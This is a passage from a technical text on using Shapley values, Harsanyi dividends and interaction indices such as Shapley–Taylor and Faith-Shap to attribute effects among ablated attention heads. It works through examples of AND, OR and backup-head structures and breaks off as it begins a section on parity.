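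The four readings of C, from 0 to 4, differ only in how many of the other heads they assume are intact. For a list of ten heads, Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in how much weight they give extreme contexts. Contexts with at most one of the other nine heads intact get 20% of the weight in a Shapley value and 2% in a Banzhaf value. The same percentages apply to contexts with at most one of the nine ablated. If scores from heavily ablated networks are unreliable, as seems likely for the logit difference, the Banzhaf value is less affected by them. But it also gives very little weight to nearly intact networks, which are closest to normal operation.

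### Unequal shares

Equal division follows from the symmetry axiom, and one can reject that axiom. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, consider two players who earn 1 together and nothing separately. The Shapley value gives each of them ½. They argue that this can be inappropriate if the project requires more effort from one player, if one represents a larger constituency, or if one is the better bargainer. A weighted Shapley value, which Shapley himself introduced, gives each player a positive weight λ_i and divides every dividend in proportion to the weights of the coalition's members:

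φ_i^λ(v) = Σ_{T∋i} m(T) · λ_i / (sum of the weights in T)

Random orderings can also produce these shares if players with more weight tend to arrive later. We build the ordering from last to first, choosing each player from those who remain with probability proportional to weight. The first member of T we choose is the last member of T to arrive, and the probability that this player is i equals i's share of the weight in T.

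Suppose C has weight 2 and A and B have weight 1 each. C's score then rises from 2.17 to 2.83, and A's and B's scores fall to 1.25 and 0.92. The total is still 5.

In the game u_T, ablating any one member of T has the same effect as ablating any other. The case for equal shares in an ablation experiment is therefore that an unequal split must rely on information other than the coalition values.

Such information often exists. Since A and B read what C writes, a researcher might treat C as the source of what depends on it and assign it the full dividends of AC, BC and ABC, which gives scores of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 4 for C. Another might credit A and B, the heads that turn C's information into an answer, which gives 3, 2 and 0. The first rule amounts to always restoring C last, so C's score is its knock-out damage, while the second amounts to always restoring C first, so its score is its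 solo gain. *Distributing Dividends in Games with Ordered Players* (van den Brink, van der Laan and Vasil'ev, 2007) studies how to share dividends when a directed graph orders the players. The order of layers in a transformer is an obvious candidate for such a graph, but it doesn't settle whether earlier or later heads should get the credit.

Kalai and Samet's point about constituencies also applies to networks. Suppose one player is a whole layer of twelve heads, the other is a single head from another layer, and the score rises only if all thirteen heads are intact. Equal division gives the layer half of the dividend. If the experimenter lists the thirteen heads as separate players, the layer's heads together get 12/13, even though the network is the same.

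Kalai and Samet point out that the axioms they use to characterize the weighted values do not fix the weights. They also describe a second family of weighted values, which divides the dividends of the dual game instead. The dual of a game v assigns v(N) − v(N∖S) to each coalition S, which in an ablation experiment is the knock-out damage D(S). With equal shares, dividing the dividends of D gives the same result as dividing those of v. In the three-head game, the dividends of D are 2, 1 and 4 for the single heads, 2 for AB, −2 for AC, −1 for BC and −1 for the triple, and dividing them equally again gives 5/3, 7/6 and 13/6. The two calculations no longer agree when the shares are unequal, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use such shares. With a weight of 2, C gets 2.83 from the dividends of v but only 1.5 from those of D, so the extra weight raises its score in one calculation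 and lowers it in the other.

The Shapley value is the same whether one starts from the ablated network and adds components or starts from the intact network and removes them, whereas the dividends depend on the starting point. This is a better argument for equal shares than symmetry alone. The Banzhaf value has the same property.

One can relax the rule further by choosing the shares separately for each coalition, provided that they are non-negative, add up to 1 and do not depend on the game. The set of all score vectors obtained this way is called the Harsanyi set or the selectope. Dehez (2015) traces the study of such divisions to Hammer, Peled and Sorensen (1977) and Vasil'ev (1978). In *The selectope for cooperative games*, Derks, Haller and Peters build the set from "selectors", each of which assigns every coalition's whole dividend to one of its members, and then take all mixtures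 of the results. The set contains the weighted Shapley values and all averages over random orderings, whatever their probabilities.

It also contains scores outside the range of a player's marginal contributions. C could get the full dividends of AC and BC and none of the triple's −1, for a score of 5, or it could get only the −1. C's marginal contributions all lie between 0 and 4. Random orderings can't produce such scores, because a player who arrives last in a large coalition also arrives last in every smaller coalition that includes it, so a player's share can't be larger in a coalition than in a smaller one inside it that includes the player. *Characterizations of the random order values by Harsanyi payoff vectors* identifies a condition called strong monotonicity that holds exactly for the sharing rules that come from random orderings.

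### Games invisible to single-player values

Each of these values replaces 2ⁿ numbers with n, so it discards information. Two heads that each add 1 point independently get the same Shapley and Banzhaf values as two heads that together add 2 points, but only when both are intact. Faigle and Grabisch show how to find all games to which a given linear value assigns the same numbers. For the Shapley value with ten players, the differences between such games form a 1,014-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional space of games.

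Computing several values can recover some of the lost information. For example, the solo gain, which is a semivalue, distinguishes the two pairs of heads just described. Every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight p_k depends only on the number k of players already in the coalition, and different semivalues emphasize different coalition sizes.

Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, works out what all semivalues together can reveal, using dividends as coordinates. A player i gets m(T) on joining a coalition that already contains the other t − 1 members of T. The number of such coalitions with k players is "n − t choose k − t + 1", which depends on T only through its size t. The total weight of m(T) is therefore the same for every coalition of that size:

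γ(t) = Σ_k (n − t choose k − t + 1) p_k

Let L_i(t) be the sum of the dividends of all coalitions of order t that contain i. Every semivalue then has the form

ψ_i(v) = Σ_t γ(t) L_i(t)

The Shapley value has γ(t) = 1/t, and the Banzhaf value has γ(t) = 1/2^(t−1). Fried also proves that the weights p and γ determine each other, so all the semivalues of a game together determine only each player's total dividend at each order.

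Three players are too few for this to cause any loss. In the example, the pair totals are 2 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. These are three equations in three unknown pair dividends, and their only solution is −1, 3 and 2. Four players have six pair dividends but still only one equation each. Take the game in which

m(12) = m(34) = 1, m(13) = m(24) = −1

and all other dividends are zero. Each player belongs to one pair with a dividend of 1 and one with a dividend of −1, so every total is zero. All four players get zero from the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and every other semivalue, including the solo gain and the knock-out damage.

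Such a game can be part of a larger one that looks well behaved. Suppose each of four heads adds 2 points to a score that starts at 0, and add the game above to that score. The total is 2 for any single head, 6 for any three heads and 8 for all four, and restoring a head never lowers it. But the total is 5 with heads 1 and 2 intact and 3 with heads 1 and 3 intact. Every semivalue gives each head a value of 2, so a researcher who wants to keep the best two heads can't use these values to choose them, but could do so by measuring each pair once.

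These games were known before Fried's preprint, which credits Norman Kleinberg and Jeffrey Weiss (1985) and Rafael Amer, Jean Derks and José Miguel Giménez (2003). Fried adds the description in terms of dividends and shows that the four-player pattern, with the same extra players added to each pair where necessary, generates all invisible games of any size. *What Multichoice Values Cannot See* (2026) extends the question to players who can participate at several levels.

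The number of independent totals is n² − n + 1. For four players that is 13 of the 15 non-empty dividends, but for ten it is 91 of 1,023, and for the 26 heads of the larger circuit game it is 651 of about 67 million. These counts show only how much could be missing. Fried measured how much semivalues capture in several kinds of ten-player games, as a fraction of the squared coalition values. The fraction averaged 0.996 for games of sharing an airport's costs and 0.904 for weighted voting, but 0.089 for games with random values. It was 0.591 for a unanimity game of four players.

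Fried concludes that the Shapley value has a good record partly because economists applied it to games that suit it, and he expects it to do worse in fields such as component attribution. His table doesn't test this, because it includes no trained network, and a network's coalition values are unlikely to resemble independent random numbers. The measure also depends on the choice of coordinates. When applied to dividends instead of coalition values, it gives 0.64 for random games and 0.048 for the unanimity game.

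Weighted Shapley values avoid this problem because a player's share of a dividend depends on its partners. If player 2 in the four-player game has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, player 1 gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 and player 4 gets 1/6. Fried proves that the weighted values for all possible weights together determine the dividend of every non-empty coalition. In practice this is a poor way to compute the dividends, because the equations are so sensitive to rounding that some wrongly appear redundant in ordinary computer arithmetic with only six players. Scores for pairs of players show the four-player pattern much more directly.

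## How interaction indices divide the dividends among pairs and larger groups

The four-player game that every semivalue misses has no dividends above order 2, so each pair's score can simply be its dividend. Where larger groups have dividends too, we must decide how much of them to count towards each pair, since the dividend of ABC concerns A and B as well as C. An interaction index is a rule for this. It scores a group S by adding weighted dividends of the coalitions T that contain S:

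I(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} w(s, t) · m(T)

Here s and t are the numbers of players in S and T. The standard indices count S's own dividend in full, so w(s, s) = 1, but they differ in the weights they give to the larger coalitions.

### Averaging an interaction over contexts

In the three-head game, the interaction between A and B is −1 with C ablated and −2 with C intact. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal argue in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that a measure of interaction should reflect what happens when two players join other coalitions, not only what they achieve by themselves. In 1972, Owen had already proposed averaging a pair's interaction over the coalitions it can join, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered this average about twenty years later. Grabisch then extended it to larger groups as the Shapley interaction index, and Roubens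 introduced a counterpart based on the Banzhaf value.

The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices both average the discrete derivative with respect to S over all subsets of the other n − s players. The Banzhaf index weights every subset equally, while the Shapley index gives each subset size the same total weight and divides it equally among the subsets of that size.

The weights on the dividends follow as they did for single players. If each player outside S is intact with probability x, independently of the others, the other t − s members of T are all intact with probability x^(t−s), so the expected interaction is

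Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) · x^(t−s)

For A and B this is −1 − x. As before, setting x to ½ gives the Banzhaf version, with weights 1/2^(t−s). Averaging over all x from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley version, with weights 1/(t − s + 1).

Merging players is a more intuitive way to get the same weights. In the unanimity game of T, the members of S achieve nothing unless all of them are intact, so merging them into one player changes nothing. The merged game has t − s + 1 players who matter. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/(t − s + 1), and the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2^(t−s). Fujimoto and colleagues adopt this consistency under merging as an axiom. It replaces an older recursive axiom, which defines the interaction between A and B as A's Shapley value with B always intact minus A's Shapley value with B always ablated. That difference is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, the same result as averaging −1 − x.

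They also prove that, under their axioms, every index that averages interactions over contexts, with weights that depend only on the numbers of players, corresponds to some probability distribution for x. This family includes the dividend, with x fixed at 0, and the co-Möbius transform, with x fixed at 1. Fujimoto and colleagues call these two the internal and external interaction indices.

### Why Shapley and Banzhaf agree on three heads but not on four

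The Shapley and Banzhaf indices of AB are both −1.5. They are equal because, with three players, only one coalition is larger than a given pair. The expected interaction is therefore linear in x, and the average of a linear function over an interval equals its value at the midpoint. With a fourth player, the expected interaction can include a term in x², and the two indices can differ because the average of x² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, while its value at ½ is 1/4.

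The difference can change the sign of a score. Suppose heads 1 and 2 have a pair dividend of −3, all four heads together have a dividend of 10, and all other dividends are zero. The expected interaction between heads 1 and 2 is −3 + 10x². The Banzhaf index is −0.5, so the heads appear redundant, while the Shapley index is +0.33, so they appear complementary. Each description holds in some contexts, because the interaction is +7 when heads 3 and 4 are both intact and −3 otherwise.

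The ratio of the Shapley weight to the Banzhaf weight grows with the order of the dividend. For example, a dividend of order 10 counts towards each of its pairs with a weight of 1/9 in the Shapley index and 1/256 in the Banzhaf index.

### Shapley–Taylor and scores that add up

Neither index's scores generally add up to the game's total value. In the three-head game, the Shapley values of the single heads already add up to the 5 points available. The three pairs have Shapley indices of −1.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and the triple has −1, so all the scores together add up to 6.5. The excess can grow without limit. In a unanimity game of n players, the pair scores alone sum to n/2, although the game's value never exceeds 1.

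Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal removed the excess in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). Their index requires the researcher to choose a top order k, the size of the largest groups to be scored. It extends efficiency to groups, so that the scores of all non-empty groups of up to k players must add up to v(N) − v(∅). A further axiom, interaction distribution, keeps the dividends of large coalitions out of the scores below order k. The result is

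- for s < k, the plain dividend m(S);
- for s = k, the sum of m(T)/(t choose k) over all coalitions T that contain S.

The weights follow from the same kind of argument that determined the Shapley value. The dividend of a group T with t > k players may go only to the k-player groups within T. There are "t choose k" such groups. Symmetry makes their shares equal and efficiency makes the shares add up to 1, so each share is 1/(t choose k). At k = 2, each pair in the three-head game gets a third of the triple's dividend, so the index for AB is −1 − 1/3 = −4/3.

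Random orderings produce the same index. If the players arrive one at a time, the dividend of a coalition with more than k members goes to the last k of them to arrive, whereas the Shapley value gives it to the last one. Each ordering assigns every dividend exactly once. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out, the scores therefore sum to the total value for each ordering, so some orderings can have more probability than others without losing efficiency. This extends the random-order values for single players to groups.

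"Taylor" in the name refers to the Taylor expansion of the multilinear polynomial around the point where every player is ablated. The scores below order k are the terms of this expansion, and the scores at order k make up the remainder. A head's score at k = 2 is therefore just its solo gain, which can be unwelcome because C scores 0 despite its large knock-out damage.

### Faith-Shap as a weighted fit

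Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object to both the recursive axiom and interaction distribution as less natural than Shapley's own axioms. They start instead from the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted least-squares fit. Faith-Shap extends the fit from a linear function to a polynomial with terms up to order k. It chooses the scores E(T) that minimize

Σ_S μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} E(T)]²

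subject to an exact fit for the empty coalition and for N. For the other coalitions, the weight μ(S) is proportional to

(n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

In a ten-head game, a coalition with one or nine heads intact has 70 times the weight of a coalition with five. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other fit of this type satisfies linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the rule that any group containing a null player gets a score of zero. At k = 1, the fit gives the Shapley values.

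In terms of dividends, the score of a group S with s ≤ k is

m(S) + (−1)^(k−s) · [s/(k + s)] · (k choose s) · Σ_{T⊋S, t>k} [(t−1 choose k) / (t+k−1 choose k+s)] · m(T)

At k = 2 the formula simplifies. A pair gets its own dividend plus 6/(t(t + 1)) times the dividend of every larger group that contains it. A single player gets its own dividend minus 2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) times the dividend of every group of three or more that contains it. For AB, the triple's weight is 6/12, so the score is −1 − 1/2 = −1.5.

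Because of the minus sign for single players, the triple's dividend of −1 raises each single head's score by 1/6, so C scores 1/6 although its dividend is 0. Each pair's score falls by 1/2. The changes add up to −1, the whole dividend, but they are adjustments of a curve fit and only loosely shares. For a dividend of order 10, the pairs together receive about 245% of it and the single players about −145%.

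| Group | Dividend | Shapley index | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.17 |
| B | 1 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.17 |
| C | 0 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| AB | −1 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.50 |
| AC | 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| BC | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| ABC | −1 | −1 | −1 | not scored | not scored |
| Sum | 5 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 5 | 5 |

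The sum of v(∅) and the scores of the groups inside a coalition approximates the coalition's value. With Shapley–Taylor scores, this sum is exact for single heads but off by 1/3 for each two-head coalition. With Faith-Shap scores, it is off by 1/6 for all six coalitions of one or two heads, so the squared errors add up to 1/6, half the Shapley–Taylor total.

If every coalition has equal weight and the fit need not be exact for any of them, the squared errors fall to 1/8. Grabisch and colleagues derived this fit for every order, and Tsai and colleagues call its coefficients Faith-Banzhaf. The coefficients at the top order k equal the Banzhaf interaction indices, but those at lower orders differ. The coefficients generally do not sum to v(N) − v(∅).

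Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The players were words, and ablating a word meant deleting it. One review, which the model classified as positive, began "I have Never forgot this movie". The words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818, the largest interaction in the review. With single-word scores alone, both words would have counted against the positive classification.

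### Truncation is where the efficient indices part

When k = n, every group gets a score, and both efficient indices, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, return the dividends. Shapley–Taylor already gives every group below the top order its plain dividend. The only group at the top order is now N itself, and since N contains just one group of n players, its dividend is not divided. For Faith-Shap, the polynomial now has 2ⁿ coefficients and can match all 2ⁿ coalition values exactly. Only one polynomial does so, and its coefficients are the dividends.

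With a lower k, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap still assign every dividend of order k or less entirely to its own group, and differ only in how they distribute the dividends of larger coalitions. In the example, their values for AB differ only because Shapley–Taylor adds a third of the triple's −1 to the pair and Faith-Shap adds half. If the triple's dividend were 0, both would give AB a value of −1, as would the Shapley and Banzhaf indices, but the latter two would still assign parts of the pair dividends to single heads.

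At k = 2, the pair scores are all averages of the same expected interaction over x, and we can order them by the values of x they emphasize. The weights apply to dividends of order 3, 4 and 10.

| Pair score | Distribution of x | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 10 | Score of AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | density 2(1 − x) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 | −4/3 |
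| Banzhaf | always ½ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/256 | −3/2 |
| Faith-Shap | density 6x(1 − x) | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 | −3/2 |
| Shapley | uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 | −3/2 |
| Co-Möbius | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to contexts in which most other heads are ablated. Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley all have an average x of ½, so they agree on AB. In the four-head example with dividends of −3 and 10, Shapley–Taylor gives the pair of heads 1 and 2 a score of −1.33, while Faith-Shap gives it exactly 0. Across the four indices, two of the pair's scores are negative, one is positive and one is zero.

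The Shapley and Banzhaf indices do not depend on k. Even when every group has a score, a group's score includes shares of the dividends of any larger groups that contain it. We can still recover the dividends from the scores. For example, subtracting half of ABC's score from AB's score of −1.5 gives AB's dividend of −1. Grabisch and colleagues give the general formula, which uses powers of −½ for the Banzhaf index and the Bernoulli numbers for the Shapley index.

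Applying the Shapley inverse only to the scores up to order k produces another efficient index, which *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists as n-Shapley values. At k = 2, this subtracts half of every pair's score from each member's individual score. In the three-head game this index matches Faith-Shap, but with four players the pair weight is 1/3 for n-Shapley values and 3/10 for Faith-Shap. The software library shapiq can compute interaction indices exactly from the dividends and aggregate basic interaction scores into an efficient index.

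### Methods as rules for distributing synergies

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn put these and other indices into a common framework. They use "synergy" for an extension of the dividend to models with continuous inputs. For a fixed input and baseline, a synergy is a dividend. If a method is linear, its scores for a model are the sums of its scores for the model's synergies, so the method is fully specified by how it distributes each synergy among the groups it may report.

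The axioms then restrict how each synergy is distributed. Efficiency, also called completeness, requires the portions to add up to the whole synergy. The null-feature rule allows portions to go only to subgroups of the synergy's own group. When features are either present or absent, symmetry requires subgroups of the same size to receive equal portions. The baseline test requires a synergy of order k or less to stay with its own group. Interaction distribution also requires larger synergies to go only to groups of exactly k features.

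An interaction index can be efficient without assigning each small group its full dividend, as Recursive Shapley shows. At k = 2, it applies the Shapley value twice, first dividing a synergy among the players and then dividing each player's portion again. A pair keeps only half of its own dividend as an interaction, and each member gets a quarter. The method therefore fails the baseline test, even when k = n. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that keeps every synergy of order k or less intact and divides only the larger ones recursively.

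| Method, k = 2 | Pair dividend: to the pair | To each member | Triple dividend: to each pair | To each member | Score of AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 | −1.50 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/9 | −0.72 |
| Augmented Recursive Shapley | 1 | 0 | 2/9 | 1/9 | −1.22 |

These rules are symmetric partly because an on-off experiment measures the output only with each input fully on or fully off. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where both inputs move from 0 to 2. The Shapley value credits each input with half of the increase, because the output is 0 whenever either input is at its baseline. Integrated Gradients, a method that follows the function's slope from the baseline to the input, credits the first input with 100/101 of the increase. An experimenter could also partly ablate a network's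 heads and use the results to divide a dividend. But the division would then depend on the path between baseline and normal output, and intermediate outputs may be as unnatural for a network as zeros.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists. They suggest a method such as Shapley–Taylor for finding strong interactions of a particular size, and a recursive method for emphasizing all interactions up to that size. This seems right for truncated reports, but it is less compelling when the complete table is available, because the researcher can then calculate all these scores without choosing a method in advance.

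### Raw dividends or an index

The main argument for reporting dividends is that they keep each group's effect separate. An index value of −1.5 for A and B could come from a pair dividend of −1.5 alone, from a pair dividend of −1 and a triple dividend of −1, or from many other combinations. Dividends of opposite sign can also cancel in an index. In a three-way parity test, each pair has a dividend of −2 but a Shapley and Banzhaf index of 0. The complete set of index scores contains the same information as the dividends, but recovering the dividends requires scores of every order, and indices are usually used to report only the low orders.

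The obvious argument for using an interaction index is that it gives far fewer numbers. For 26 heads, there are 351 scores for single heads and pairs, compared with about 67 million dividends. Listing only the dividends of those 351 groups would be just as short, but their sum may be far from the full model's value. The scores of an efficient index at least add up to the whole difference between the intact and the fully ablated network.

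Tsai and colleagues give an example that supports averaging more strongly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. A person alone produces nothing, and a group of s ≥ 2 people produces s points minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't cooperate. Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible summary would credit each person with about 1 and each pair with about −0.1. Faith-Shap at k = 2 gives 0.95 and −0.091.

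The dividends are very different. Each single person has 0, each pair +1.9, each group of three −3, each group of four +4, and so on with alternating signs up to −11 for all eleven. The requirement of two people changes only the values of the eleven single-person coalitions, but it creates large dividends for groups of every size. Someone who read the pair dividends as typical interactions would conclude that people help each other a great deal, when in most contexts the interaction between two people is −0.1.

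Averaging over contexts helps only if the unusual contexts get little weight. Suppose that, in a group of eleven, the interaction between two people is +1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in all larger contexts. The Shapley index weights the ten context sizes equally and gives 0. Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small contexts and yields +0.1. The Banzhaf index weights all 512 contexts equally, and it gives about −0.114 because only 10 of them are unusual. In a version with a penalty of 0.2 per pair, all eleven people together produce 0, and Shapley–Taylor assigns 0 to every person and every pair, although a group of five still produces 3 points.

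Tsai and colleagues take this as evidence for Faith-Shap, but whether it is depends on what the reader wants to know. A person working alone produces nothing. The dividends and Shapley–Taylor give this value correctly, while Faith-Shap's fit predicts 0.95. For a network, there is some reason to prefer averaging, because heavily ablated runs are the least like normal operation, and a quirk in those few runs would spread through the dividends in the same way. An alternative to averaging is to measure the interaction directly in the intact network.

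Averaging also reduces noise. If the errors in the coalition values of a ten-head game are independent and equally large, the error of a pair's dividend is typically twice that of one coalition value, compared with 0.34 times for the pair's Shapley index and 0.125 times for its Banzhaf index. This comparison somewhat favors the indices, because they use all 1,024 coalition values and the dividend uses four. Devoting all the runs to those four coalitions, with 256 times as many prompts for each, would make the dividend as precise as the Banzhaf index. The indices need fewer runs overall because a single table of coalition values supplies them for all 45 pairs. Noise in raw dividends is a more serious problem at higher orders.

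A researcher studying one pair of heads can avoid much of the choice of index by reporting the pair's interaction twice, once with all other listed heads ablated and once with all of them intact. This takes eight coalition values, however long the list is. If the two numbers differ, at least one larger coalition containing the pair has a non-zero dividend. Such dividends can also exist when the numbers match, because they may cancel.

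## Functions with known structure and what their dividends show

We know the mechanism of a simple logical rule, so we can work out its dividends by hand and check how well they describe that mechanism. This is hard to check for a trained network because nobody knows in advance how its parts interact.

### AND, OR and backup heads

Suppose a score is 1 when all k heads are intact and 0 otherwise. This AND rule is the unanimity game of the k heads, so its only non-zero dividend is +1, for the whole group.

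Under an OR rule, the score is 1 when at least one of the k heads is intact. It is 0 only if every head is ablated, which gives the polynomial

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_k)

Multiplying this out gives every non-empty group of s heads the dividend (−1)^(s+1). With three heads, for example, each head has a dividend of +1, each pair −1 and the triple +1. With k heads, there are 2ᵏ − 1 non-zero dividends, or 1,023 for ten heads. If only the dividends for single heads and pairs are kept, the predicted score of the intact ten-head network is 10 − 45 = −35, while the true score is 1.

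This matters because OR is the simplest form of backup. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, give the example of a model that recognizes French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly changes the output, but replacing every word does. They also mention the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

In partial backup, a primary head P adds 1 point whenever it is intact, and a backup head B adds b points only when P is ablated. The score is x_P + b·x_B(1 − x_P), so the dividends are 1 for P, b for B and −b for the pair. With b = 1 this is the OR rule, and the dividends would be the same if both heads always wrote the answer and a later layer capped their total at 1 point. A negative pair dividend is therefore evidence that the heads overlap, but it doesn't show whether B was inactive while P was intact or active but redundant.

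High-order dividends also need careful interpretation. Suppose the score is 1 when at least two of three heads are intact and 0 otherwise. Each pair then has a dividend of +1, and the triple has a dividend of −2, even though the rule never requires all three heads. When all three are intact, the pairs' dividends add up to 3 but the score is only 1, so the triple's dividend subtracts the excess.

OR rules also cause problems for automated circuit searches. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, and attributes incomplete circuits to OR gates, which standard methods often detect only in part. For example, a method that ablates heads one at a time and discards each one whose removal leaves the score unchanged will discard two heads of a three-head OR and keep the third. Which head it keeps depends on the order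 of ablation, which is consistent with the paper's report that such circuits vary between runs. The paper's remedy combines noising with denoising.

### Adding OR terms to the dividends

One response to the long list of dividends is to allow OR rules as building blocks. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, treat input words as players. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only together, which suggests an AND. In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word alone makes the verdict negative, which suggests an OR.

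Li and Zhang show that any game can be written with OR terms alone, as a constant plus one term for each non-empty group. A group's term counts whenever at least one of its members is intact. The terms are again unique:

I_OR(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(N∖L)

An OR of ten heads has one OR term, but an AND of ten heads has 1,023. Since a network may contain both, Li and Zhang split the coalition values into two parts, v = v_AND + v_OR, and compute dividends for the first part and OR terms for the second. They choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. They can also allow a small error in each reconstructed coalition value, for instance up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅).

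For the three-head game, one of the best splits is

1 + OR(A, B) + 3x_A x_C + 2x_B x_C − x_A x_B x_C

where OR(A, B) is 1 if A or B is intact. Apart from the constant, this has four terms, against six non-zero dividends, and it displays the overlap between A and B directly. The absolute values of its terms add up to 7, compared with 9 for the dividends.

The price is that the answer is no longer unique. The expression

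1 + 2·OR(A, B) − OR(A, B, C) + x_C + 2x_A x_C + x_B x_C

also reproduces all eight coalition values, and its terms also add up to 7 in absolute value, the minimum for this game. In this version C has an effect of its own, and the three heads together form an OR, not an AND. Both descriptions fit every possible ablation, so no further experiment on these three heads could decide between them. The dividends are less concise here, but two researchers with the same table will always report the same ones.

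Some questions call for OR terms. In *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) treat patches of a generated image as players. For each set of patches, they look for the smallest change to an intermediate layer's output that still lets the network produce those patches. If part of that output is responsible for a region, the network needs it to produce any set containing at least one patch from the region, which is an OR relation. The values are vectors instead of single scores, so the formula is applied to each coordinate separately.

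### Ablating from the intact network

Most ablation experiments start with the full model and remove a few heads. The natural quantity to study is then the dual game D(K) = v(N) − v(N∖K), the damage from removing the set of heads K. Its interaction terms are the dividends of D, written m_D(K). For a pair of heads, the dividend is the joint damage minus the sum of the two separate damages.

We can find these terms from the OR rule. Take a game with only one non-zero dividend, m(T). Ablating any member of T destroys the whole contribution, so the damage is m(T) if at least one member of T is ablated and 0 otherwise. In other words, an AND of intact heads is an OR of ablated heads. The OR formula gives every non-empty group K inside T an interaction term of (−1)^{|K|+1} m(T). Adding up the contributions of all coalitions T gives

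m_D(K) = (−1)^{|K|+1} Σ_{T⊇K} m(T)

The sum on the right is the co-Möbius transform. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, define it directly from knock-outs, as

b(K) = Σ_{L⊆K} (−1)^{|L|} v(N∖L)

For a pair of heads in a list of ten, this takes four runs with at least eight of the listed heads intact, whereas the pair's dividend comes from heavily ablated runs. In the three-head game, the two results differ in both size and sign.

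| Pair | Dividend | Sum over supersets | Separate damages | Joint damage | Excess damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 | +2 |
| AC | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 | −2 |
| BC | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 | −1 |

Ablating A and B together leaves only C, and the score falls from 6 to 1. This joint damage of 5 exceeds the sum of the separate damages by 2 because each head can partly replace the other when only one is ablated. Ablating A and C together does less damage than the sum of their separate damages. Much of A's contribution depends on C, so ablating A does less damage once C is gone.

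Backup therefore makes the joint damage greater than the sum of the single damages, and an AND makes it smaller. Knocking out two heads in a pure OR causes no damage separately and 1 point together, while knocking out two heads in a pure AND causes 1 point each and still only 1 point together. Someone who calls any positive interaction "synergy" would mislabel both cases if the interaction were computed from knock-outs. The sign reverses only for groups of even size, because the factor (−1)^{|K|+1} is +1 for odd sizes, such as triples.

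A knock-out measurement with its sign changed is still not a dividend, because it also includes the dividends of all larger groups containing the one knocked out. In the earlier four-head example with dividends of −3 and 10, knocking out heads 1 and 2 gives an excess damage of −7, which indicates an AND, although the pair's own dividend is −3.

Comparing the formulas also shows that Li and Zhang's OR term I_OR(K) equals m_D(K) for every non-empty group K. The constant v(N) in D cancels from the alternating sum. In the three-head game, for example, the OR term of AB is +2, the excess damage in the table. A mixture of AND and OR terms thus combines effects measured from the fully ablated network with effects measured from the intact one. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) classes OR interactions as a specific kind of AND interaction, which is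 accurate once "intact" and "ablated" are swapped.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a cheap check for interactions that also starts from the intact model. Ablate a set of heads together, and compare the damage with the sum of the damages from ablating each head alone. If the two differ, some of the heads interact. For a set K, the difference is

D(K) − Σ_{i∈K} D(i) = −Σ_T (|T ∩ K| − 1) m(T)

where the sum on the right covers the coalitions T that share at least two heads with K. As MacLeod and colleagues acknowledge, equality can also mean that interactions cancel. The four-player game that every semivalue misses is such a case, because knocking out all four players together also causes no damage.

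### Parity and the choice of baseline

The baseline defines what it means for a player to be absent, and the parity function shows how much this choice matters. Let the players be three input bits, and let the function return 1 if an odd number of them are 1. We want to explain why it returns 1 on the input (1, 1, 1).

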